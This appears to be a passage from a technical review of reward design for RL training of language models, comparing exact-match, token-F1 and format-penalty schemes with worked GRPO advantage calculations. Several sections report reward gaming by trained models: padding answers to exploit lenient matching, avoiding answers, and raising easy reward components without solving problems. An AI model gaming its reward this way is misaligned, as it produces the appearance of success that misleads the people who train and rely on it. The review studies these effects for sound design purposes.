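Song and colleagues also tested a third reward, cover exact match, which gives full reward to any answer that contains the reference. It accepts "President James Madison" but gives no partial credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with each reward and tested it on three question collections, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference. Average accuracy was 39.7% with exact match, 59.5% with cover exact match and 60.6% with token-F1.

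Rewarding token-F1 gave accuracy 21 points higher than rewarding exact match, but only 1.1 points higher than rewarding cover exact match. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from accepting correct answers that are worded differently, rather than from rewarding wrong answers that come close. The accuracy measure favours cover exact match, but the pattern is similar when only strict matches count, with averages of 36.3% for exact match, 50.5% for cover exact match and 53.0% for token-F1.

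A model can also exploit cover exact match by giving long answers, which have more chances to contain the reference. Song and colleagues found that this reward often led to long answers with irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the same behaviour with a reward it calls exact match, and uses token-F1 instead for that reason. Strict exact match would give a padded answer no reward, so the check was probably looser. Token-F1 discourages padding because every extra word lowers the score, but it doesn't necessarily produce shorter answers than strict exact match. In the first 250 steps of Xu and colleagues' runs, answers were about 18% longer with token-F1.

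The *R1-Searcher* comparison has two weaknesses. First, exact match gave +1 or −1 while token-F1 ranged from 0 to 1, yet malformed output lost 2 points in every case. The format penalty therefore equalled the gap between a right and a wrong answer under exact match, but was twice that gap under token-F1. Second, exact match trailed token-F1 by only 3.4 points on HotpotQA but by 34.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although both collections supplied training questions. Strictness alone should have hurt both, so something else may have gone wrong in the exact-match run.

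### Why the search experiments disagree

The table gives the percentage of exact matches after training. Each study used its own set of test questions or its own search system, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| Study | Model | Algorithm | Exact-match reward | Token-F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | GRPO | 27.1 | 30.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 29.7 | 28.8 |
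| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Reinforce++ | 36.3 | 53.0 |

The algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, not from a group, so a wrong answer can have a negative advantage even when every attempt at the question fails. The PPO runs therefore did not have the weakness that may have held back exact match in the 0.8-billion-parameter runs.

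The training questions also differed in difficulty. Xu and colleagues used Natural Questions, where most answers require a single fact, and HotpotQA, where they require two. MuSiQue is harder. More than half the questions in the main training stage of *R1-Searcher* were ones that a similar model had needed over 20 attempts to answer. Token-F1 did better in the two studies with harder questions, as one would expect if it helps when exact matches are rare. But the studies also differed in model, algorithm and scoring, and none varied question difficulty while comparing exact match with token-F1.

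The cause of answer avoidance is unresolved. Jayadas and colleagues argue that neither model size nor the lack of a floor predicts it, since their plain token-F1 runs had no floor and did not collapse. Those runs show that a missing floor is not enough to cause it, but the evidence on size is weaker. *R1-Searcher* subtracted 2 points from a rollout without a properly tagged answer, so its success at 7 billion parameters doesn't show that token-F1 is safe at that size without such a penalty. *ZeroSearch* used token-F1 without a format term and reports consistently well-formed responses.

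### Numerical closeness in mathematics

For a numerical answer, partial credit can depend on the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the correct value. This makes sense when the task is to estimate a quantity, such as reading a value from a chart, where an answer that is 1% off is still useful. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) trains models on this task with a reward that falls smoothly from 1 for a perfect reading to 0 at an error of 2%.

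An exact calculation is different, because a small error in the result may hide a large error in the method. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, scores the closeness of an answer $\hat y$ to the correct value $y$ as

$$\alpha e^{-\epsilon} + \frac{\beta}{1+d} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[d<1], \qquad \epsilon = \frac{|\hat y-y|}{\max(|y|,1)}, \qquad d = \bigl|\log_{10}|\hat y| - \log_{10}|y|\bigr|$$

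Here $\epsilon$ is the relative error, and $d$ is the difference in order of magnitude. The last term adds $\gamma$ if the answer is within a factor of ten of the correct value. Applied to the train problem, where the correct speed is 72 kilometres per hour, the formula gives these scores if each weight is one third:

| Answer | How the model got it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Correct method with a slip in the arithmetic | 0.99 |
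| 450 | Multiplied distance by time instead of dividing | 0.52 |
| 1.2 | Correct division, but in kilometres per minute | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | A wild guess | 0.12 |

The attempt that multiplied instead of dividing scores twice as much as the one that only used the wrong unit. *What Broke & Why* warns that a wrong process can give a number close to the right one in this way, and recommends rewarding intermediate steps only where a trustworthy checker can verify each one.

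Sahoo compared four rewards by training Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with four rollouts per problem. The hard reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong answer in the required format. The continuous reward combined the answer's numerical closeness to the correct one with three other scores. The first was higher when the model assigned its own text a higher probability, the second counted features such as length, step words and mathematical symbols, and the third measured agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The remaining two rewards were hybrids that changed gradually between steps 50 and 150, one from hard to continuous and the other from continuous to hard.

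The hard reward gave 40% accuracy, the continuous reward 28% and each hybrid 33%. The average training reward was again higher for the less accurate method, at 0.589 for the continuous reward and 0.287 for the hard one. Sahoo suggests that the model improved the easier components, such as predictability, without getting more answers right.

The results give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that the hybrids improved convergence speed and training stability. The hybrids' accuracy peaked at step 4, while the hard reward's peaked at step 5 and was 7 points higher. The stability measure is $1/(1+\text{variance of the reward})$, so a constant reward would get a perfect score even though the model would learn nothing from it. Even on this measure, the hybrid that moved from continuous to hard scored lowest of the four.

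These accuracy figures come from one seed and 100 test problems, so the 7-point gap could easily be chance and the 12-point gap is only suggestive. The 40% accuracy is also low for this model on school word problems. In Mroueh's experiment, a model an eighth of the size reached 37.5% on the same collection, so something other than the reward may have limited the scores. The continuous reward combined four components, so the experiment can't show whether numerical closeness itself did any harm. *Physics-R1* (2026) has the same limitation, since it compares a binary reward with a five-part one. It recommends the binary reward for physics problems, arguing that the extra parts reward mathematical typesetting features that a model can produce without solving the problem.

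*CADENCE* (2026) shows that rewarding numerical closeness may add little signal. In the first 100 steps of one experiment, about 49% of rollouts were correct. Partial credit went to about 12% of the rest, which raised the share of rollouts with a non-zero reward to 55%. As with pass rates for code, partial credit can also weaken the signal in groups that already contain a correct answer.

### Comparing rewards before training

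Much of the apparent benefit of token-F1 may come from giving credit to correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects, so the designer should first improve the checker, for example by listing alternative answers or adding a model judge. The designer can then rescore the rollouts that were sampled earlier to predict the share of useful groups, using each candidate reward to see how many more groups would contain differences in score.

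A reviewer should also read about 100 rollouts with a token-F1 score between 0 and 1, and sort them into correct answers worded differently from the reference and wrong answers that share words with it. If most are correct, a better checker will reward them without rewarding mistakes. If most are wrong, the reviewer can judge whether the shared words reflect progress. Getting three names out of four right usually does reflect progress, but the shared word in "James Monroe" does not.

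Partial credit therefore suits lists better than single names or numbers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent trained with a model judge that gives partial credit for list and description answers. To guard against shortcuts, the judge scores only rollouts that contain an explicit final answer, and a positive reward requires at least two successful tool calls.

For mathematics problems with one exact answer, none of these experiments gives a good reason to replace a terminal reward. For search agents, token-F1 is worth testing if exact matches are still rare after the checker has been fixed. The training program should log the share of rollouts that give an answer separately from the accuracy of those answers. If the share falls while accuracy holds steady, the model is avoiding answers. A small penalty for giving no answer fixed this for Xu and colleagues.

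## Setting the size and form of a format penalty

In the search experiments of Xu and colleagues, subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer was enough to stop answer avoidance. Other projects subtract 1 for malformed output, and some give no credit for a correct answer that breaks the format rule. A penalty's strength depends on how the reward combines it with the answer score and on the other rollouts in the group.

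### Bonuses, penalties, gates and floors

A reward can account for format in four ways. An added bonus raises the score of well-formed output, whether the answer is right or wrong. An added penalty lowers the score of malformed output. A gate replaces the answer score with a fixed low value whenever the output is malformed. A floor gives well-formed wrong answers a small positive score, while malformed output gets 0.

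The table applies each form to the train problem, where the prompt requires a boxed answer and the correct answer is 72. It assumes that the checker can also read an answer outside the box. The floor follows *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), which awards 0.1 for the required tags and another 1 for a correct answer, but only if the tags are in place.

| Form | 72 in a box | 74 in a box | 72 without a box | 74 without a box |
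|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gate at −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus and the penalty are equivalent, as they were for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the first two rows differ only by a constant 0.5. The floor amounts to a small gate, because subtracting 0.1 from every score in the last row gives 1, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

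This equivalence requires every rollout to receive the constant exactly once, so it fails when the reward is given on each turn. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) trains a tool-using agent with +0.1 for each well-formed call that runs, −0.1 for a well-formed call that fails and −0.2 for a malformed call or an invented tool name. An agent that solves the task with one call and then finishes earns 0.1 for the call, 0.2 for finishing and 1 for the solution. Three unnecessary well-formed calls that run would add 0.3. If the reward only subtracted for bad calls, the agent would gain nothing by making extra ones.

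The choice between a penalty and a gate matters most for a correct but malformed answer. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one boxed correct answer, one unboxed correct answer and six boxed wrong answers. If a penalty subtracts 0.5 from the unboxed answer's reward, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +0.90, so training still reinforces the solution. If a gate replaces its reward with −0.5, its advantage is −1.44, while the wrong answers get only −0.16 each. A subtracted penalty of more than 1 also ranks the unboxed correct answer below a boxed wrong one.

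A gate makes sense if the software using the output can't read malformed text, because a correct answer in the wrong format is then useless. If the box is only there to help the checker, a gate discourages good mathematics over a minor fault. When the checker can't find an answer outside the box, both forms give the unboxed 72 the same score of −0.5.

With a plain reward of 1 or 0, a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0 if the checker reads only the required format. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses such a reward with no separate format term, and most of its tasks ask for the answer in a box, a tag or a block of structured data.

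### Keeping malformed output at the bottom

A gate can backfire if some well-formed outputs score lower than malformed ones. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to write factual texts as lists of separate claims. A response that breaks the structure, or fails their checks for relevance and faithfulness, gets −1. Otherwise, each correct claim scores 0.4 and each wrong claim scores −0.6.

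A response consisting of two wrong claims therefore scores −1.2, less than a malformed response. In Liu and Wang's tests, 45.7% of the untrained model's claims in biographies were correct. A ten-claim biography at that rate would score about −1.4, so the model could score higher by breaking the structure. Liu and Wang first trained the model on well-structured examples, then enforced the structure in a separate stage of reinforcement learning, which may have kept malformed output too rare for this to matter.

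*SyncPlan* (2026), which trains models to write coordinated plans, has a similar weakness. It deducts 0.1 for a response that can't be parsed, 0.3 for one that refers to a non-existent target, and 1.0 for a plan that ends in deadlock. It also adds reward for progress, but a plan that ends in deadlock would need 0.9 more of this reward than an unparsable response to match its total.

*ToolRLA* (2026) excludes malformed rollouts from positive reinforcement, so that the model can't offset format errors with better task performance. Scoring these rollouts 0 wouldn't guarantee this, because the scheme deducts 10 points for a compliance violation. One such deduction from a well-formed rollout can pull the group's mean below 0, and a malformed rollout scored 0 would then get a positive advantage. A designer can prevent this by capping the advantage of malformed rollouts at zero, or by scoring them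 below the lowest possible score for a well-formed rollout.

### A group with one success

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one that solves the task and scores 1, five that are well-formed but wrong and score 0, and two that are malformed and score $-\phi$, where $\phi$ is the size of the penalty. With $\phi = 1$, the mean is $(1-2)/8 = -0.125$ and the standard deviation is about 0.60. The table gives the GRPO advantages for a range of penalties.

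| Penalty | Solved | Well-formed wrong, each | Malformed, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | +2.63 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +2.31 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 1 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| 10 | +0.76 | +0.54 | −1.73 |

A penalty of 0.1 hardly changes the solved rollout's advantage, and training then discourages malformed output twice as strongly as a well-formed wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, training reinforces the five well-formed wrong answers, which together receive 36% of the positive weight. With a penalty of 10, they receive 78%.

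The point at which this starts follows from the group's mean. If $s$ rollouts are solved and $m$ are malformed, the mean score is

$$\bar r = \frac{s - \phi m}{G}$$

A well-formed wrong answer scores 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the mean is negative:

$$\phi m > s$$

Training reinforces well-formed wrong answers when the penalty times the number of malformed rollouts exceeds the number of solved ones. The same condition holds for RLOO, because leaving the wrong answer's own score of 0 out of the average doesn't change the average's sign.

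For rewards on another scale, the relevant quantity is the relative penalty. This is the gap between a well-formed wrong answer and a malformed one, divided by the gap between a solved task and a well-formed wrong answer:

$$\phi = \frac{r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{malformed}}}{r_{\text{solved}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A designer can estimate the limit from rollouts sampled before training. If the model solves 5% of attempts at a task and 20% are malformed, a relative penalty above 0.25 will reinforce well-formed wrong answers on average. It is best to estimate the limit separately for each task, since it is zero for a task the model never solves.

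Reinforcing wrong answers isn't always harmful. If the wrong answers have little in common except their format, the model will mainly learn the format from them. But if they share a bad habit, as they may, such as guessing after a line or two of working, training strengthens that habit along with the format.

A large penalty can also shrink the differences in advantage between good and poor responses under GRPO. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to fix software bugs. A malformed response gets −1, and any other response gets a score from 0 to 1 for its textual similarity to the real fix. Suppose a group consists of seven well-formed fixes that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The best and worst have advantages of +1.67 and −1.67. Adding one malformed response increases the standard deviation so much that these become +0.76 and −0.02, less than a quarter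 as far apart.

### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Many groups on hard tasks contain no success at all. Suppose six rollouts are well-formed but wrong and two are malformed. The mean is $-\phi/4$ and the standard deviation is $0.433\phi$, so GRPO gives

$$A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0.25\,\phi}{0.433\,\phi} \approx +0.58, \qquad A_{\text{malformed}} = \frac{-0.75\,\phi}{0.433\,\phi} \approx -1.73$$

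GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so when those rewards differ only by the format penalty, the size of the penalty cancels out, and a deduction of 0.01 has the same effect as a deduction of 10. Practical versions of GRPO, such as the one Yang and colleagues use, add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero, so a penalty would have a weaker effect only if it were about as small as that constant.

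Under RLOO, the update scales with the penalty:

| Penalty | GRPO, wrong | GRPO, malformed | RLOO, wrong | RLOO, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.29 | −0.86 |

A penalty of 0.1 keeps format a minor concern with RLOO, but with GRPO it does so only in groups that contain a success. Suppose 1% of the model's attempts at a task succeed and 25% are malformed. In groups of eight, about 8% will contain a success, 9% will contain only well-formed wrong answers, and 83% will differ only in format. Without a penalty, the last 83% would contribute nothing to the update. With a penalty of any size, they all push the model towards the format at full strength.

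This also distorts the count of useful groups. The share of groups whose scores differ would rise from 8% to 91%, but the share from which the model can learn to solve the task would stay at 8%. A designer should therefore count only the groups that differ in correctness. Dynamic sampling should use the same test, because a program that compares total scores will keep groups that differ only in format.

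To keep a small penalty small, the training program can skip the division by the standard deviation. It can also normalise the answer and format scores separately, then weight the two advantages before adding them. With a format weight of 0.1, the group without a success would have advantages of +0.06 and −0.17. *GDPO* (2026), short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, is named for this separate normalisation.

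Another option is to adjust the penalty for each group. *SmartThinker* (2026) does this for length, limiting the weight of its length term so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage and no wrong answer a positive one. The corresponding limit for format is $\phi \le s/m$. It allows a penalty of up to 0.5 in the group with one success and two malformed rollouts, and no penalty in a group without a success. The penalty would then do almost nothing to improve the format of a model that rarely solves anything.

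*TEMPO* (2026), a method for training models to make forecasts about past events, sets the advantage of malformed rollouts directly. If a group has at least two valid rollouts, the malformed ones get

$$\max\bigl(\min(\mathbf a) - 1,\; -5\max(\mathbf a)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf a$ contains the advantages of the valid rollouts. The first term places malformed output one point below the worst valid rollout, and the second prevents the penalty from dominating the update. If all the rollouts are malformed, the program skips the group. Applied to the group with one success, with only the six valid rollouts normalised together, the formula gives +2.24 for the solved rollout, −0.45 for each wrong one and −1.45 for each malformed one. The wrong answers remain discouraged.

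The cap can leave a malformed rollout ranked above the worst valid one, although the paper states that malformed rollouts always rank below it. If six rollouts are solved, one is wrong and one is malformed, the same calculation gives the wrong rollout an advantage of −2.45 and the malformed one −2.04. If all the valid rollouts have the same score, their advantages are zero and so is the penalty. Such ties should be rarer when the reward has many possible values than when it is 1 or 0.

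### When a risky tool call is worth attempting

Penalties for malformed tool calls can make it better for a model not to use the tool. Suppose the model can either guess an answer, which is always well-formed and right with probability $g$, or try a tool call. The call leads to a solved task with probability $p$ and is malformed with probability $e$. Otherwise, the result is a well-formed wrong answer, which scores 0. The tool call has the higher expected score if

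$$p - \phi e > g$$

If guesses are right 10% of the time, and tool calls solve the task 30% of the time but are malformed 40% of the time, the expected scores are:

| Penalty | Tool call | Safe guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The break-even penalty is $(p-g)/e$, or 0.5 here. With a penalty of 1, the model earns more by guessing, even though the tool triples its chance of success. It then makes fewer tool calls and has fewer chances to learn to make them correctly. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) makes a related calculation for mathematics answers. If a correct answer earns about 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the expected reward is positive only when the model is right more than half the time.

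A gate lowers the expected score especially sharply on long tasks. If an agent makes ten calls and each has a 5% chance of being malformed, the chance of at least one malformed call is about 40%. Suppose the agent solves the task 60% of the time whether or not a call is malformed. With a single deduction of 1 for any malformed call, the expected score is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$. With a gate at −1, successes that include a malformed call earn no credit, and the expected score falls to about −0.04. Guessing without the tool, if its expected score is 0.10, is then better than using the tool under the gate but worse under the deduction.

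GRPO can discourage tool calls even when the condition favours them, because it gives so much weight to groups without a success. Suppose guesses never succeed, while tool calls solve the task 2% of the time and are malformed 40% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02, a tool call has an expected score of $0.02 - 0.008 = 0.012$, compared with 0 for a guess. In groups of eight with four tool attempts and four guesses, 92% contain no success. One malformed call in such a group gives the four tool attempts a combined advantage of −1.5, and four malformed calls give −4.0. A group with one success gives them about +1.5, but fewer than 8% of groups contain a success. On average, the negative contributions outweigh the positive by more than ten to one, so the model learns to guess. RLOO would slightly favour the tool, consistent with the expected scores.

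With GRPO, computing the advantages on sampled groups is therefore a safer way to test a penalty than comparing expected scores. The total advantage of the rollouts that use a tool shows whether the first update will encourage or discourage its use.

### Values in published rewards

Published rewards vary widely in the size of their format term, and their scales make them hard to compare at a glance.

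In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Correct format earned +1 and incorrect format −1. The answer earned +2 if it was right, −1.5 if it was wrong and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. The program checked the answer only if the format was valid, so a malformed response got −3 in total, even if it contained the right answer.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes two format penalties that replace the accuracy score. A response with a missing or incorrect reasoning block gets −1, and one that never reaches its end marker gets −0.5. Wrong answers in the correct format score between −1 and −0.5, and the score rises with length up to 3,702 tokens. An unfinished response therefore scores the same as a long wrong answer and more than a short one. A correct answer gets 1, or as little as 0.5 if it is close to the length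 limit.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets a model submit up to three programs per problem and shows it the results of public tests after each failed attempt. The final program gets +1 if it passes all the tests and −1 if it fails any. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote responses without valid code before its final one, which didn't directly lower its reward, so *RLEF* added a penalty of 0.2 for each such response. Two invalid responses followed by a correct program still score 0.6, far above a failure. *RLEF* trains with PPO, so the penalty doesn't cancel within a group as it can under GRPO.

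Two reports use a bonus for correct format. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for correct format, weighting them equally as *DeepSeek-R1* does. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, train models to answer questions about images and weight accuracy at 0.8 and format at 0.2. On tasks that require a box, a response with the right tags gets half the format score if it has no box or more than one.

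The values in the table exclude any terms for length or repetition. Those in the malformed column are for outputs whose answer is also wrong, which matters only for the two bonus schemes.

| Source | Solved | Well-formed but wrong | Malformed | Relative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehring and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −0.2 per invalid response | 0.1 per invalid response |
| Sarch and colleagues | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
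| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | −1 (reasoning block) or −0.5 (unfinished) | 0.33 or 0, for long wrong answers |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.71 |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 to 1, by similarity | −1 | 1 or more |
| Liu and Wang | +0.4 per correct claim | −0.6 per wrong claim | −1 | Depends on the claims |

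The larger the relative penalty, the more easily a reward would reinforce well-formed wrong answers if it were used with comparisons within a group. At 0.25, this takes more than four malformed rollouts for each solved one, compared with only about 1.4 at 0.71. The relative penalty for Wei and colleagues depends on the quality of the unsuccessful fixes. If these typically score 0.5, malformed output scores 1.5 less and a perfect fix only 0.5 more, so the relative penalty is 3.

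Agent rewards often combine several forms of bonus and penalty. *MATCH* (2026) adds a small bonus for valid format and subtracts a fixed amount when a required tool call is missing. *ToolSciVer* (2026) rewards a readable final response and deducts for each malformed tool turn and failed execution, so an agent that makes one bad call loses less than one that makes many.

A large project can do without a format term. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists the extra reward terms for five training runs, and these concern length, attempts cut off by a limit, and agents that run for too long. In its tool-use run, the large deductions are for harmful actions. An agent that causes an unrequested side effect can't score above 0, however many of the task's criteria it meets.

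### Getting well-formed output without a penalty

If most malformed responses contain a usable answer, the simplest remedy is a more lenient parser. *Tool-R0* (2026) reads tool calls with a relaxed parser and converts them to a standard form, a name and a set of arguments, before comparing them with the reference. It still gives no reward to calls with an ellipsis in place of real content, which a lenient parser might otherwise accept. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* uses a language model to check the answer when its program can't find a boxed one. Leniency in training helps only if the deployed system is equally lenient. For example, the training parser should reject a misplaced comma if the software that receives the tool calls rejects it, and correct it if that software does.

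*Tool-R0* replaces the all-or-nothing format check with a graded one. It awards 0.3 for the required tag, 0.3 if the content can be parsed and 0.4 if the parsed content includes at least one usable call. This gives a model a training signal before it can write a complete call, but GRPO can enlarge small differences in these scores when every call is wrong.

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output during sampling. Before the model picks each token, a program removes every token that would break the required grammar. In a tool call, it can require a closing bracket or allow only the names of existing tools. The call can still have the wrong arguments, and a length limit can still cut it off. The model also doesn't necessarily learn the format, so the deployed system needs the same constraint.

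Constrained decoding also creates a mismatch, because the rollouts are sampled from the restricted probabilities while the update normally uses the model's own. Yang and colleagues' Guided-RLVR has a similar mismatch. It raises the probability of certain words during sampling but computes the update with the unmodified probabilities, without correcting for the difference. With constrained decoding, a training program can instead apply the same restriction when it computes the probabilities for the update.

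Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening tag of the reasoning section, which they found made the instructions much easier for a base model to follow. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write blocks of Python code that conflicted with their format. Changing the prompt and penalising certain formatting styles didn't fully solve this, so they used a different model. A designer who can choose the format could avoid such a conflict by adopting one that the model already uses.

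Supervised examples can teach a format before reinforcement learning starts. During supervised training, Phi-4-reasoning began to use the reasoning tags very early, while its accuracy kept improving throughout. The dataset had over 1.4 million examples, but it was mainly meant to teach reasoning. To teach only the format, a designer can use Liu and Wang's method. They prompted a model with a few handwritten demonstrations, discarded the responses that broke the structure, and trained on the rest after correcting their confidence estimates. This method doesn't require a stronger model if the existing one produces the format at least occasionally.

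A designer who still needs a penalty can limit it to the start of training. *RODS* (2026) trains a tool-using agent in three stages. The first rewards only well-formed messages and tool calls, and the other two reward the share of turns that the agent resolves. The formula printed for the first stage gives no reward unless the rollout contains a tool call, but it mistakenly counts only calls that failed. An agent whose calls all ran successfully would get 0, while one whose calls were all well-formed but failed when executed could get the maximum of 2. Anyone who adapts the formula should count successful calls as well.

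Phasing out a penalty gradually doesn't work well with GRPO. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the advantages in a group without a success at +0.58 for well-formed rollouts and −1.73 for malformed ones. As malformed output becomes rarer, each remaining case gets a larger negative advantage, reaching −2.65 for one malformed rollout among seven well-formed wrong ones. The training program should set the penalty to zero once the malformed share has stayed low for some time, or apply it to a shrinking fraction of groups. On tasks that the model sometimes solves, the checker will continue to favour readable answers. On tasks that it never solves, nothing will maintain the format once the penalty is gone, so the program should log the malformed share by task and restore the penalty if it rises.

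## What format rules did to accuracy in controlled comparisons

The arithmetic of a format penalty shows how it could harm or help a model, but measuring its actual effect requires training the same model with and without a format term. Such comparisons have produced conflicting results. A penalty for missing answer boxes made two models worse at mathematics, while format rewards helped several search and tool-using agents.

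### A penalty for missing answer boxes

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base models on GSM8K and MATH in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Their default reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response breaking the format rule, such as one without a boxed answer. A correct answer outside the box therefore scored lower than a wrong answer inside it.

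Llama's responses soon grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen followed the rule from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values in its text. For scale, the main runs with the default reward raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen.

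Zeng and colleagues argue that many base models can't follow the rule at first, so the penalty punishes correct solutions and discourages exploration. This is plausible for Llama, but the prompt complicates the comparison. In the main runs, Llama's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but not for a boxed answer, and the paper doesn't state which prompt the penalised run used. If it used the same prompt, the penalty enforced a rule that the prompt hadn't stated. If it used the longer prompt, which asks for a box, the prompt may have caused some of the harm. In preliminary experiments, that prompt led weaker models to write irrelevant text early on and made training unstable.

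A similar collapse happened without any format penalty when the problems were too hard. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on three sets of about 8,000 problems each. On the hardest set, the model rarely earned a reward, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, was less accurate after training on easier problems. Mistral on hard problems and Llama under the penalty may both have failed because too few rollouts were rewarded. A strict format rule makes rewards harder to earn on every problem for a model that often breaks the rule.

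Qwen rarely broke the format rule at first, so its decline needs a different explanation. The format penalty may have acted as a length penalty, though the paper doesn't test this. A response that reaches the length limit usually has no boxed answer, so it scores −1 instead of 0. In a group with four correct answers, three wrong ones and one unfinished response, this changes the unfinished response's GRPO advantage from −1.00 to −1.98. Training would then favour shorter reasoning, even on problems that need longer reasoning.

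Teaching the format through supervised examples can also reduce accuracy. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, its average accuracy was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% with 10 steps and 38.9% with 200. The examples did not specifically teach an answer format, but the result is a reason to keep such a stage short.

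### Search agents that need the right tags

The original Search-R1 agent had no format reward, and some of the same researchers later tested that choice. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained agents that must put each query inside search tags, since otherwise the search engine doesn't run. The format check required matching tags in the right order, with reasoning before every search and before the answer, and no text outside the tags. The reward was equivalent to

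$$r = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda f$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer matches exactly and $f$ is 1 if the format is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. A correct but malformed rollout therefore receives $1-\lambda$ of the full reward. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven question collections.

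| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, no format reward | PPO, format reward | GRPO, no format reward | GRPO, format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

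Accuracy rose with the format reward in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four, although the paper says the reward "consistently" improves performance. If the reward made no difference, chance alone would produce at least eight rises about one time in five. The average change was +4.0 points for base models and +0.1 for instruction-tuned ones.

Each configuration has only one result. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiments, runs of a smaller search agent with the same reward but different seeds differed by up to 5 points. By that standard, only three of the twelve changes are clearly larger than chance variation, all of them gains of at least 7 points by base models.

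The method also gave runs with a format reward more chances to produce a good score, because Jin and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the best one for each model size. They trained for up to 600 steps, and if a run collapsed, they used its last checkpoint before the collapse. The table therefore doesn't show whether the format reward made collapse more or less likely.

The 3-billion-parameter base model improved mainly on questions that require several linked facts. With PPO, its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 30.8% on the four collections of such questions, but only from 47.6% to 49.8% on the three general collections. This would be expected if the format reward taught the model to search repeatedly. The 7-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO improved by similar amounts on both kinds of question, so learning to search repeatedly is unlikely to explain all the gains.

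Jin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the 7-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO. A small value had little effect on final accuracy, and a very large one reduced it. When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format scores higher than a correct answer in the wrong format. Larger values made the training reward converge faster, but that reward includes the format score, so faster convergence doesn't show that the model learned to answer questions faster.

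### Search results written by the model

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer similar questions without a search engine. The model writes a query and then the search results itself, drawing on what it learned in pretraining. They used the same reward formula with $\lambda = 0.1$ and trained mainly with GRPO, with five rollouts per question.

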